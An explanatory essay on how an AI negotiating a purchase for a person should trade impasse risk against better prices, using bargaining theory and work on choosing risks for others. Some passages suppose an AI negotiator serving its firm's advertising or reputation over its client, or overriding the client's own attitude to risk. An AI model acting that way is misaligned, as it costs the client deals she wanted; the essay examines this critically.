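# How an AI Negotiating for a Person Should Weigh the Risk of Impasse Against Better Terms

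## What is at stake when an AI holds out for better terms?

An AI negotiator is an AI system with authority to make, refuse or accept offers for someone else. Companies already sell this service. CarEdge, an American car-buying firm, launched its version in July 2025. The customer names the vehicle she wants, and the software contacts dealers from its own email address and phone number to negotiate the price. Smith (2025) reported in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle...* that the service had more than 2,000 paying customers in its first two months. By May 2026, the company's agents had handled over 100,000 negotiations with human sellers, according to CDG News' *First publicly known agent-to-agent car deal goes down in Salt Lake City* (2026).

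A negotiator in that position can nearly always ask for a little more, but each request risks the dealer losing patience or selling the car to someone else. Economists and negotiation scholars have a vocabulary for this trade-off, which one hypothetical purchase can introduce.

### A used car and two limits

A woman asks an AI to buy her a particular used car. She is the principal, the person for whom the negotiator acts. The seller, who may be a human or another AI, is the counterparty. Her outside option, what she gets if the talks fail, is a similar car across town for $9,600. The car she asked for has fewer miles, which is worth $400 to her. Her reservation price, the worst price at which she still prefers this deal to her outside option, is therefore $10,000.

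The legal scholar Russell Korobkin derives a limit in the same way in an article that *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010) reprints for law students. In his example, a buyer wants a catering business and could have a rival one for $190,000. His limit for the business under negotiation is $200,000 if it is worth $10,000 more to him than the rival, and $180,000 if it is worth $10,000 less. He can also lower his limit by searching for better alternatives. If he finds a business as good as the first seller's for $175,000, he should pay the first seller no more than that.

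Textbooks usually call the outside option a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The phrase suggests walking out for good, but Sebenius (2016) argues in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that this reading is too narrow, because the best alternative to a deal today may be either a deal with another seller or more talks with the same one. By his rule, a negotiator should accept no deal worth less than the expected value of what would follow a "no". He also distinguishes a tactical "no", which keeps the talks going, from a final one. An AI that holds out is usually giving a tactical "no", but it risks the seller taking it as final or somebody else buying the car in the meantime.

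The seller has a reservation price too, and the AI does not know it. Suppose it is $8,000. Any price between $8,000 and $10,000 then leaves both sides better off, and this interval is the bargaining range (negotiation scholars also say "zone of possible agreement", or ZOPA). A party's surplus is how much better it does from the deal than from its outside option. At a price of $8,600, the buyer gains $1,400 and the seller $600. If the seller's limit were $10,500, there would be no bargaining range. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, stress that neither party knows at the start whether a bargaining range exists, because each knows only its own limit. An impasse, a negotiation that ends without agreement, leaves both worse off than a deal would if there is a bargaining range, but is the right result if there is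 none.

### Three ways to fail the buyer

An AI that holds out for better terms can lose a deal that both sides wanted. Suppose its client would pay up to $10,000 and the seller would accept as little as $8,000, but the AI bids $7,500, calls the bid final, and the seller hangs up. Neither side gets anything. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a paper on bargaining between language models, counts total welfare as the whole surplus, here $2,000, if the parties agree on any price in that range, and zero if they make no deal. By this measure, a bad price changes only how the two sides split the surplus, while an impasse forfeits all of it.

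The AI can also close on needlessly poor terms. For example, it might pay $9,800 to a seller who would have taken $8,600. The buyer is still $200 better off than she would have been across town, so the purchase was not a mistake, but she paid $1,200 more than she had to. If the seller's limit had been $9,700, a price of $9,800 would have been close to the best that anyone could get. Judging how well the AI negotiated therefore requires knowing the seller's limit, which only the seller knows.

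Finally, the AI can accept a deal when walking away would have been better. If it pays $10,400, the buyer ends up $400 worse off than if she had sent it across town. Korobkin calls this "the most basic negotiating mistake". Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *How to Find the ZOPA in Business Negotiations*, calls it the agreement trap, and says its causes include wanting to justify effort already spent and wanting to please the other side.

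The same guide opens with only two mistakes, agreeing against one's interest and walking away from a good deal. An AI buyer with a $10,000 limit could avoid both by taking any price under the limit and refusing any price above it. However, an acceptable but overpriced deal gives the AI a reason to press for a lower price, which puts the deal at risk. Refusing to pay more than $10,000 involves no such trade-off, because the buyer loses nothing worth having if the limit is right.

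Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, sort the risks of delegated bargaining a little differently, into broken budgets, overpayment, deadlock and early settlement. Deadlock corresponds to the lost deal, provided a bargaining range existed. Overpayment and early settlement are mostly cases of needlessly poor terms. A broken budget differs from a bad purchase because a budget is what the buyer can or will spend, whereas a bad purchase exceeds her reservation price, which is what the deal is worth to her given what else she could do. Someone with $15,000 in the bank and a good alternative at $9,600 should refuse to pay $11,000, but an AI given only the bank balance would have no basis for refusing.

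### Why the obvious scores mislead

The agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, is the easiest result to count, but an AI can push it close to 100% by accepting whatever the seller asks. Where no bargaining range exists, a higher rate is a worse result, because every agreement leaves at least one party worse off than no deal. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI negotiators, therefore counts agreements separately depending on whether a mutually good deal is possible. The bias towards counting deals is older than AI. In SMU's *Deal or No Deal* (2015), Robin Pinkley, a management professor, complains that most dictionaries define negotiation as reaching agreement, when the aim should be to reach agreement only where it beats impasse.

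Price is the other obvious measure. CarEdge's chief executive told Smith that the agent saves users over $1,000 on average, along with about five hours of correspondence. In one example, the agent brought a Toyota RAV4 down from a first quote of $37,356 to $35,600. These savings are hard to interpret because they are measured from the dealer's opening quote, while the buyer's surplus is measured from her own reservation price. A high opening quote therefore makes the saving look larger. An average over completed purchases also leaves out the cars that customers wanted but did not get, and none of the figures Smith reports counts those.

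Leaving failed negotiations out of the average price matters because hard bargaining changes which deals close. An AI that never offers more than $8,500 will buy only from sellers who will accept that much or less. Its average price will be low partly because the average excludes sellers who wanted more.

To compare negotiators fairly, one has to put the failed negotiations back in:

Expected surplus = probability of a deal × average surplus given a deal

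The second factor is the conditional surplus, the average surplus over only the negotiations that ended in a deal. Every negotiation ends in either a deal or an impasse, so the overall average surplus is the probability of a deal times the average surplus from a deal, plus the probability of an impasse times the surplus from an impasse. The impasse term is zero because surplus is measured from the outside option, which is exactly what the buyer gets after an impasse. The overall average is therefore the probability of a deal times the conditional surplus. Zhang and colleagues use this identity to split an AI's performance into its success at getting deals and the value it extracts from them.

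An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Three AIs each attempt 100 purchases for buyers with a $10,000 limit, and every purchase has a bargaining range.

| Negotiator | Deals closed | Average price paid | Conditional surplus | Expected surplus per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 95 | $9,500 | $500 | $475 |
| Intermediate | 70 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Tough | 30 | $8,500 | $1,500 | $450 |

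The accommodating AI reaches the most agreements and the tough AI gets the best average price, but the intermediate AI has the highest expected surplus and the tough AI the lowest. Moderation isn't always best, however. If the tough AI had closed 50 deals instead of 30, its expected surplus would have been $750, the highest of the three. How hard to push depends on how fast the chance of a deal falls as the demands rise, which in turn depends on what the AI can infer about sellers' limits.

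Although an impasse is scored as zero, the identity still counts the loss of a good deal, as a lower probability of a deal. A buyer who could have had the car at $8,600 but instead buys the one across town has missed out on $1,400. The zero also assumes that the outside option is still there when the talks end. If the AI haggles for ten days and somebody else buys the car across town, the buyer is worse off after an impasse than she was when she set her limit. Delay can cost her money even if that car is still available, for instance if she takes taxis to work in the meantime. In such cases an impasse should be scored as a negative number, which makes holding out less attractive than the simple product suggests.

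### What delegation adds

All of this would also apply to a buyer who did her own haggling, but she would feel the loss if the car went to someone else. An AI negotiator has no use for a car, and access to the one in the CarEdge case costs a flat $40 for a month, so any caution it shows about impasse has to come from its training or instructions. The firm behind it bears some of the consequences through its reputation, but because that reputation is built on advertised savings, low prices on closed deals help it more directly than lost deals hurt it.

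The AI may also not know how much its principal would lose from an impasse. Two buyers might each type "$10,000 maximum". One is the woman with the good alternative across town. The other starts a job on Monday in a town without buses, has found no other car, and typed $10,000 because that is all she has. The car might well be worth $13,000 to her, so losing it at a price of $9,000 would cost her $4,000, against $1,000 for the first buyer. An AI that takes the same risk of impasse for both will serve at least one of them badly. The TERMS-Bench simulations avoid this difficulty because Zhang and colleagues fix the value of both sides' outside options at zero. Real people's circumstances differ, and many people will not think to explain them.

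Better market data would not close this gap. Korobkin gives the example of a plaintiff with a 75% chance of winning $100,000 at trial. The expected award is $75,000, which a competent system could estimate from past verdicts. But the plaintiff might sensibly settle for $50,000 to escape the fees, the strain and the risk of getting nothing, or he might insist on $85,000 because he wants a jury to vindicate him in public. His choice depends on his own preferences, which the AI can't learn from the case file. A person's limit can also change during the negotiation. Sebenius imagines a car buyer who learns, while haggling with a dealer, that she has just won a new car. Unless she tells her AI, it will keep bargaining from a limit that no longer applies.

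After a purchase, the principal can compare the price with her limit and see whether the AI exceeded it, but she is much less likely to notice poor terms. The Program on Negotiation observes in *Why Negotiations Fail* that people often don't learn they could have got better terms until later, if ever, as with car buyers who think they got a bargain without having researched the lowest price. A deal lost unnecessarily is even harder to detect. If the AI stops at $8,500, it can truthfully report that the seller would not come down far enough, whether the seller would have accepted $8,600 or insisted on $10,500. In the CarEdge service, the agent handles all the dealer's messages, thirteen exchanges in the case of one Honda Accord, while the customer stays anonymous until she is ready to buy. She pays largely to avoid that correspondence, but without it she can't see when the dealer is losing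 patience.

A person who buys a car every few years can learn only a little from the deals that fell through. An AI that negotiates for buyers may conduct thousands of negotiations in that time, so its willingness to risk an impasse is more like a policy than a single decision, and whoever runs it can judge it by average results. But each buyer has only one car to buy, and other customers' average gains don't help her if her negotiation fails.

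Suppose the seller has come down to $9,200. The AI estimates that one more refusal would probably lower the price by a few hundred dollars but might end the talks. The buyer is at work, and all she has told the AI is "$10,000". How much risk of losing the car should the AI take for a better price, and whose attitude to that risk should it follow?

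## How much risk of impasse maximises expected gain?

Suppose the AI can make only one offer for the car, and a refusal leaves the buyer with a surplus of zero. The AI judges from recent sales of similar cars that the seller's minimum is equally likely to be any figure from $7,000 to $10,000. The buyer's limit is still $10,000.

### One final offer

The seller accepts any offer at or above his minimum. An offer of p dollars therefore succeeds with probability (p − 7,000) / 3,000, and a deal leaves the buyer with a surplus of 10,000 − p. Multiplying the two gives:

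Expected surplus = (p − 7,000) × (10,000 − p) / 3,000

The two brackets always add up to 3,000, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The brackets are equal at an offer of $8,500. The seller accepts that offer half the time, and the buyer gains $1,500 when he does, so her average gain is $750.

If the AI raised the offer from $8,500 to $8,600, another 3.3% of sellers would accept. Each of those deals is worth about $1,500 to the buyer, so they add roughly $50 to her average gain. But she would also pay $100 more to the half of sellers who would have accepted $8,500, which costs her $50 on average. The extra deals are worth more than the extra payments only when the offer is below $8,500, so the AI should stop there.

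| Final offer | Chance of a deal | Buyer's surplus from a deal | Buyer's expected surplus | Joint surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 33% | $2,000 | $667 | 44% |
| $8,500 | 50% | $1,500 | $750 | 25% |
| $8,800 | 60% | $1,200 | $720 | 16% |
| $9,000 | 67% | $1,000 | $667 | 11% |
| $9,500 | 83% | $500 | $417 | 3% |

The last column is the buyer's surplus plus the seller's. The average seller has a minimum of $8,500, so if every deal closed, the two sides together would gain $1,500 on average. An offer of $8,500 is rejected by the half of sellers whose minimum is higher. Deals with them would have produced $750 each on average, so the loss averages $375 per negotiation, or 25% of the $1,500.

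The AI could save all of those deals by offering $10,000, but its client would then gain nothing. Some impasse can therefore be rational for one side even when it reduces the two sides' combined gain. An AI may be doing the best it can for its client even if half its negotiations fail and every seller it loses would have sold for less than $10,000.

The table also shows that, near the best offer, the buyer can reduce the risk of impasse while giving up little expected surplus. Raising the offer from $8,500 to $8,800 lowers expected surplus by $30 and cuts the chance of impasse from 50% to 40%. Offers of $8,000 and $9,000 have the same expected surplus, but the lower one fails twice as often.

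The best offer also depends heavily on what the car is worth to the client. The car is worth $13,000 to the woman who starts a job on Monday, so her expected surplus is (p − 7,000) × (13,000 − p) / 3,000. This rises until the offer reaches $10,000, which is all she has. The AI should offer the whole sum, and every seller will accept. An offer of $8,500 would lower her average gain from $3,000 to $2,250. Her best offer is high because she has more to lose from an impasse, and the calculation assumes no aversion to risk.

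### A buyer who dislikes risk

So far the AI has maximised average gain, but a risk-averse buyer would give up some of that average to avoid ending up with nothing. Economists usually represent this with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much it matters to her, and assume that she maximises average utility instead of average money. Suppose her utility is the square root of her gain in dollars. A gain of $1,600 then has a utility of 40 and a gain of $400 has a utility of 20, so she would be as happy with a certain $400 as with a coin flip between $1,600 and nothing.

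The AI now maximises (p − 7,000) × √(10,000 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2 × (10,000 − p) = p − 7,000, so the best offer is $9,000. The seller accepts two thirds of the time, and the buyer's expected surplus is $667. Deals with the sellers who refuse, those with a minimum above $9,000, would have been worth $500 on average, so the joint loss is $167 per negotiation, or 11% of the possible joint surplus.

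Her caution costs her $83 on average, but it raises sellers' average gain by much more, from $375 to $667. It also lowers the risk of impasse from a half to a third. Whether an AI should assume that its client has this attitude, or any other, is a separate question.

### Who should concede next?

Most negotiations last more than one round, and in each round the AI must decide whether to hold its position. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule for this decision in 1930. *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) restates the rule in terms of utility. Suppose the buyer, whose limit is $10,000, has offered $8,000, and the seller, whose minimum is $7,000, is asking for $9,500.

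If the buyer accepts his price, she gains a certain $500. If she holds at $8,000, she gains $2,000 should he give in and nothing should he walk away. Holding is worth it as long as she thinks the chance of his walking away is below 75%, because a 25% chance of $2,000 is worth $500. This break-even probability is her risk limit:

Risk limit = (value of own offer − value of the other's offer) / (value of own offer − value of conflict)

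"Conflict" here means impasse, which is worth zero to both. The buyer's limit is (2,000 − 500) / 2,000 = 0.75. The seller would gain $2,500 at his own price and $1,000 at hers, so his limit is (2,500 − 1,000) / 2,500 = 0.6. Under Zeuthen's rule, the side with the lower limit concedes. Here that is the seller, who can gain $1,000 by accepting the buyer's price and so has more reason to avoid an impasse.

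He needs to concede just enough to bring the buyer's limit below his own, which means asking for less than $9,000. If he asks for $8,900, her limit falls to 0.45 and his to 0.47, so it is her turn to concede. If both keep following the rule, they end up at $8,500.

To apply this rule, an AI needs the seller's minimum as well as its own client's figures. Dias and Vetschera point out two stranger features of the rule. Each side worries that the other will quit but doesn't consider quitting itself. Each side also treats its next offer as if the other could only accept it or leave, although the rule produces a long series of counter-offers. In their own version, the talks can continue, and a party quits only if a better outside option turns up. That is probably the more realistic danger for an AI buying a used car, since the dealer is more likely to sell to another customer than to simply walk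 away.

### The Nash solution and the price of caution

If impasse is worth zero, Zeuthen's rule moves the two sides towards the price that maximises the product of their gains. At $8,000 the product is 2,000 × 1,000, or 2 million, and at $9,500 it is 500 × 2,500, or 1.25 million. The side with the lower risk limit is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product, and each concession has to give a larger product than the other side's proposal. The product is largest at $8,500, where it is 1,500 × 1,500, or 2.25 million.

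Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, had arrived at the same product without describing any offers. He asked which agreement two highly rational people would expect to reach if they had equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. He required that no other agreement be better for both, that a symmetrical situation give a symmetrical result, and that removing options they would not have chosen leave the result unchanged. Only the agreement that maximises the product of the two utility gains over no deal meets these conditions, and it is called the Nash bargaining solution. When each side values money in proportion to its amount, both get the same profit, here $1,500. According to Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, the economist John Harsanyi later translated Zeuthen's theory into modern utility terms and showed that it implies Nash's outcome.

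The final-offer calculation also gave $8,500, but for a different reason. If this seller's minimum were $8,000, the Nash solution would rise to $9,000, halfway between the two limits, but an AI that didn't know his minimum would still make a final offer of $8,500.

Risk aversion changes which side concedes first. With square-root utility, the buyer's risk limit at the opening positions is (√2,000 − √500) / √2,000, or 0.5. This is below the seller's 0.6, so the buyer now has to concede first. The Nash solution for her maximises √(10,000 − p) × (p − 7,000), the same expression that gave her best final offer, so the price is again $9,000. She gets $1,000 of the $3,000 surplus instead of $1,500, even though Nash's model contains no risk of impasse.

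Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, call the finding that risk aversion reduces a bargainer's share one of the most frequently quoted in the field, then show how much it depends on the underlying theory of choice. A square-root utility function makes the buyer dislike gambles, and it also makes her second $1,000 worth less to her than her first. Volij and Winter use a theory by Menahem Yaari that separates these two effects. Under that theory, making a risk-averse bargainer more risk-averse has no effect on the Nash division. If both bargainers love risk, the one who becomes more risk-loving does worse.

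The standard theory also has an exception. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave a player worse off than no deal, such as buying a used car that may have a gearbox fault. The more the buyer fears the fault, the lower the price must be before she will agree, so her fear gets her better terms. White's *Prudence in Bargaining* similarly finds that a risk-averse player typically receives more when the payoff from agreement is made risky. An AI buyer should therefore treat fear of losing the car as a reason to offer more and fear of a fault as a reason to offer less.

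Experiments broadly support the standard prediction. *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1988) reports three in which risk aversion was a disadvantage except where the theory predicted otherwise. The paper adds that, at the stakes used, risk aversion may matter less than focal points, the conspicuous outcomes that bargainers settle on, such as an even split. When two people negotiate the price of a car, for example, a nearby round number might affect the result more than either party's risk aversion.

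### Why no method can remove every impasse

If hidden limits cause failed deals, both sides could tell their limits to a trusted platform, which would close the deal halfway between the two limits whenever there is a bargaining range. But the buyer would pay less if she understated her limit, and the seller would earn more if he overstated his.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can produce a deal in all the cases where the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and only in those cases. In their model, one buyer and one seller bargain over a single object, and each knows privately what it is worth to them. The two values are statistically independent. Each can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance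 that a deal is worthwhile. Both sides are risk-neutral, both can refuse to take part if they expect to lose, and nobody outside subsidises them.

The proof starts from the fact that any way of bargaining has the same results as some procedure in which both sides report their values to a broker and each does at least as well by telling the truth as by exaggerating. Myerson and Satterthwaite add up the gains the two sides would need in order to be honest if every worthwhile deal were to close. They find that the most reluctant possible buyer, the most reluctant possible seller or both would have to expect a loss, and so would refuse to take part.

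In car prices, their worked example has the buyer's and seller's values each equally likely to lie anywhere from $7,000 to $10,000. The best possible procedure then closes a deal only if the buyer values the car at least $750 more than the seller does. About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so only about 16% of the surplus is lost. To close every worthwhile deal, an outsider would have to contribute $500 per negotiation, the same as the average surplus per negotiation those deals would produce.

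A simple game achieves this best result. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. A buyer with a $10,000 limit should name $9,250, and a seller with an $8,000 minimum should name about $8,417, so they trade at around $8,833. But a buyer with an $8,500 limit should name only $8,250, so she and the same seller don't trade, even though her limit is $500 above the seller's minimum. Neither has made a mistake. If she bid closer to her limit, she would make some extra deals where there is little to share, but she would pay more in the deals she would have made anyway.

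This limits what better AI negotiators can achieve. More skill at inferring the other side's limit may well reduce impasse, but no protocol will eliminate it as long as both sides have private information of this kind and bargain for themselves. A platform that brokers deals could even make impasse more common. In the same example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker maximising its own profit would close a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $1,500, so three quarters of the worthwhile deals would fail.

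Myerson and Satterthwaite's result depends on its conditions. Suppose a seller's minimum is either $7,000 or $10,000, a buyer's limit is either $6,000 or $9,000, and nothing in between is possible. A fixed price of $8,000 then closes every good deal and no bad ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite use an example of this kind to show why they rule out such gaps. Risk neutrality is another condition that may not hold. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, or if the value they place on the object depends strongly enough on their wealth. An earlier text of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists other exceptions from the literature, including markets with very many buyers and sellers, where the inefficiency shrinks towards zero. A buyer whose AI can approach fifty dealers is closer to that situation than one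 who wants a particular car.

Larsen (2014), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied negotiations at wholesale used-car auctions. He estimated that 17–24% of the pairs failed to trade although both could have gained, which wasted 12–23% of the available surplus. He also found that the unavoidable loss implied by Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't explain all of this waste. Some of the loss therefore comes from how people bargain, and better negotiators on both sides could in principle recover that part. But these were wholesale transactions, and a family selling its only car may behave quite differently.

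### When the assumptions fail

The final-offer calculation is only as accurate as the AI's beliefs about sellers. Suppose it thinks their minimums lie between $6,000 and $9,000, when the true range is still $7,000 to $10,000. It will offer $8,000, expecting two thirds of sellers to accept, but only one third will. If it errs by the same amount in the other direction, it will offer $9,000 and two thirds will accept. Either mistake costs the buyer $83 on average, but the low offer makes her twice as likely to go without the car as the high one. When the AI is unsure about the market, a buyer who dislikes risk at all is therefore better off if it errs towards the higher offer.

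Larger errors do more harm. If demand has risen and no seller will now take less than $8,600, an AI that makes final offers of $8,500 will never buy anything. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, an experimental study, found a similar pattern in people. Overconfident bargainers felt entitled to a larger share whatever the size of the surplus. When the surplus was large, they started far apart but conceded until they had a deal. When it was small, they were reluctant to concede, even though they started closer together, and often ended with nothing.

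In Dias and Vetschera's model, a party is confident if it expects the talks to end near its own offer. The more confident side makes smaller concessions and gets a better price. If both are equally confident, the result is again the Nash solution. But the model assumes that the chance of the other side quitting depends on the market, not on either side's confidence. An overconfident AI therefore gets the same advantage in the model as one with good reasons for its confidence, because making smaller concessions doesn't make the dealer more likely to quit, as it might in a real negotiation.

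Most deals also involve more than a price. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, and both gain because they value the things differently. Adding a second issue can also settle a car deal that has stalled on price. A seller whose minimum is $8,700 will refuse $8,500, but he will accept it with same-day collection if having the car off his drive today is worth $300 to him. If collecting it today costs the buyer $50, she still gains $1,450. An AI that negotiated only over price would reach an impasse here.

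Negotiating over more issues also increases what each side doesn't know about the other. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, studies two parties negotiating over two assets. This is close to the smallest step beyond Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting, yet each side's private information has three dimensions instead of one. The AI has a similar problem with its own client, because it can't trade a collection date for a discount unless it knows what a free afternoon is worth to her.

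Finally, a one-off calculation assumes that the AI won't raise its final offer. Suppose a seller refuses $8,500. The AI now knows that his minimum is higher, so its best second offer is $9,250, which half of the remaining sellers would accept. That offer is worth another $375 on average to this buyer, so she would benefit if the AI went back on its word. But dealers who meet the same AI every week will learn to expect this. If they all refuse $8,500 and wait for $9,250, the AI will buy at $9,250 three quarters of the time, and the average surplus per client will fall from $750 to about $563.

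A reputation for stubbornness can therefore be valuable even when it isn't fully deserved. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) describes a model by Abreu and Gul in which a bargainer has a small chance of being the type who never backs down. Because of that chance, ordinary bargainers also hold out for a while, which may delay agreement. In the model in Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, by contrast, a bargainer may want to seem more risk-averse than he is.

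Reputation hardly matters to a client buying one car, but it could give the firm behind the AI a reason to walk away from deals that the client would want to save. That client would then lose the deal so that later clients could get better prices.

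## Whose attitude to risk should the AI follow?

Suppose again that the seller has come down to $9,200 while the buyer is at work. If the AI accepts, she gains $800 for certain. The AI estimates that one more refusal has a 75% chance of bringing the price down to $8,800 and a 25% chance of losing the car to another customer. Refusing would gain her $900 on average, $100 more than accepting. She might still prefer the certain $800, and many decision theorists now think she could rationally do so even if every dollar mattered equally to her.

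In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) asks what this implies for people who choose on someone else's behalf. They might have to defer to that person's attitude to risk, they might have to apply one fixed attitude whatever the person prefers, or they might be free to apply any attitude a rational person could hold. A fixed attitude could be neutral, which means maximising expected value, or cautious.

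### Deferring to the buyer

One argument for deference is that a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are good for her. If the buyer would rather have the certain $800, refusing $9,200 goes against her interests, even though refusing pays more on average. Another argument is based on autonomy. The car and the money are hers, so an AI that overrides her caution for her own good is being paternalistic.

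Thoma thinks the strength of these arguments depends on what a risk attitude is. Suppose the AI refuses, the seller comes down to $8,800, and the buyer later learns that the AI risked losing a car she would gladly have bought at $9,200. If she values security for its own sake, the AI deprived her of something, despite the lower price. If caution is only her usual way of getting what she wants, she has lost nothing, because she got what she wanted another way. Then the argument from her interests fails, and the argument from autonomy becomes doubtful. Thoma compares such an attitude to a habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces, which nobody has to respect when shopping for someone else. Risk attitudes may be more central to a person's character than that, but a cautious person might still be happy for her representative to take more risks.

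Some people hire a negotiator because they give in too easily. An AI that copied such a client's haggling would deprive her of what she is paying for. Deference should therefore mean taking the risks she wants the AI to take for her, which may be greater than those she would take herself.

The case for deferring to the buyer is stronger if she has given instructions. Thoma suggests that people who agree to act as a proxy with concrete instructions are obliged to follow them, and that deference matters more when the other person would ordinarily make the choice herself. Both points apply to a buyer's AI. If she has written "don't lose this car", the AI should accept $9,200, even if holding out would do better on average.

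The permissive answer gives the chooser more freedom. Luc Bovens, whose argument Thoma discusses, thinks people can reasonably be more cautious for others than those others would be for themselves, because they feel responsible if things go badly. Thoma replies that if the choice of attitude really belongs to the chooser, it is unclear why only extra caution should be allowed. For an AI negotiator, this freedom would in practice pass to the firm that built it. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a Rethink Priorities report, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) point out that human professionals do have some leeway. A doctor need not order every test an anxious patient wants, and a financial adviser need not help a client put all his savings into crypto. By the same reasoning, a firm could refuse to bargain in a way it thinks reckless. This leeway seems much less likely to entitle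 the firm to bargain hard for a cautious client because low prices look good in its advertising.

### What if her attitude is unknown?

Many clients will give the AI only a limit, so it won't know their attitude to risk. One option is to maximise expected value, which favours nobody's temperament. *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking*, a study of how people choose for strangers, suggests that this may be the easiest criterion to justify politically when the chooser knows little about the others' preferences. But in experiments by Holt and Laury, cited by Clatterbuck and colleagues, 13–29% of participants were risk-neutral when choosing between gambles over money, while 56–81% were risk-averse. An AI that maximises expected dollars for strangers will therefore take more risk than most of them would choose.

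In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) defends a cautious default. Under her Risk Principle, when we choose for another person, we should use his attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume that he has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". She argues that nobody could fault us for a choice that no reasonable person would reject as too risky. She imagines driving a carpool and finding that the rear seatbelts don't work. She would need her passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to make them late by fixing the seatbelts, even if everyone would have preferred to set off on time.

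The words "within reason" limit how cautious the AI should be. In Buchak's theory, risk-averse people give the better outcomes less weight than their probability. She tentatively estimates that people can reasonably care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. One of her examples comes close to this limit by raising the probability of doing better to the power of 2.5. A 75% chance of gaining $1,200 then counts as a 49% chance and is worth about $585, so the AI should accept the certain $800. It should refuse $9,200 only if it is at least 85% sure of getting the car for $8,800, whereas a risk-neutral AI needs to be only 67% sure.

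For the single final offer, the same formula gives a best price of about $9,140, which 29% of sellers would refuse. So even an AI with the most risk aversion Buchak considers reasonable would sometimes lose a car its client wanted, though less often than an AI offering the risk-neutral $8,500, which half of sellers would refuse.

Buchak admits that she can't explain an asymmetry in her principle. A client who loses the car can complain that the AI took too much risk, but a client who pays $9,200 apparently can't complain that it took too little. She says only that this asymmetry fits our considered practices. Clatterbuck and colleagues reject it. They argue that a financial planner who is more cautious than his client deprives her of a chance of higher returns, and that this money is worth as much to her as money she already has. Assuming that a loss matters more than a missed gain is already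 risk-averse, so that assumption can't justify being risk-averse for her. The objection seems stronger for a used car than for a seatbelt, because a lost deal and a high price both cost the buyer money, whereas a broken seatbelt could kill a passenger.

A milder default is to assume that the client has the attitude to risk typical of people like her. Buchak is unsure whether this is justified, but her principle allows it if the evidence is good enough to count as knowledge. A firm with records of thousands of clients might have such evidence, at least for ordinary purchases.

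The AI can't use either default to work out what the car is worth to the client. Buchak thinks there is no default for preferences about outcomes themselves. If you are buying ice cream for a friend and don't know which flavour he likes, you may choose on very little evidence. An AI that knows only that the client's maximum is $10,000 is in the same position, and guessing at the client's temperament won't help.

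### The price of caution

Fixing the seatbelts makes the passengers safer no matter how cautious the driver is known to be, but a dealer who knows that a buyer is cautious can take advantage of it by changing his price.

The AI's attitude to risk affects the most the dealer can charge for the car. The risk-neutral AI values one more refusal at $900, so it will accept any price up to $9,100. The AI at Buchak's limit values it at $585, so it will accept up to about $9,415. A dealer who knows this can stop lowering his price roughly $300 sooner, provided that the AI doesn't change its estimates of what he will do next. A cautious buyer also pays more under the Nash solution.

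A dealer who negotiates against the same AI every week might work out how cautious it is, though a family selling its only car is unlikely to. The AI's default level of caution is particularly easy to learn because it is the same for every client who gives no instructions, so what the dealer learns from one client's negotiation will help him against the next.

Caution can still be right for someone who dreads losing the car, since she may think $300 a fair price for keeping it. But a client with a good alternative across town would be paying for protection she never asked for, and she could fault the AI for that. Buchak's claim that nobody could fault the cautious choice is therefore much less convincing when an opponent can profit from the caution.

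### One buyer or a thousand?

The AI bargains for one person, but the firm that builds it decides how it will bargain for everyone, and the same risk can look quite different to the firm. An AI that makes decisions for people acts as a proxy, but it may be unclear whether it represents the individual user or those who control many such systems at once, such as designers and regulators. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022).

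Thoma gives the example of an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. In a single case, choosing the certain rescue seems neither irrational nor immoral, although the gamble saves 1.5 people on average. Now suppose a designer must set one policy in advance for 100 such choices. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma argues that insisting on the certain rescue would be unreasonably cautious from the designer's position.

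The same thing happens with 1,000 car buyers who each have a $10,000 limit and face a different seller. If the AI makes every seller a final offer of $8,500, the buyers gain about $750,000 in total, and 500 of them don't get a car. If it offers $9,000, they gain about $667,000, and 333 don't get one. With this many independent negotiations, the lower offer has well under a 1% chance of producing the smaller total.

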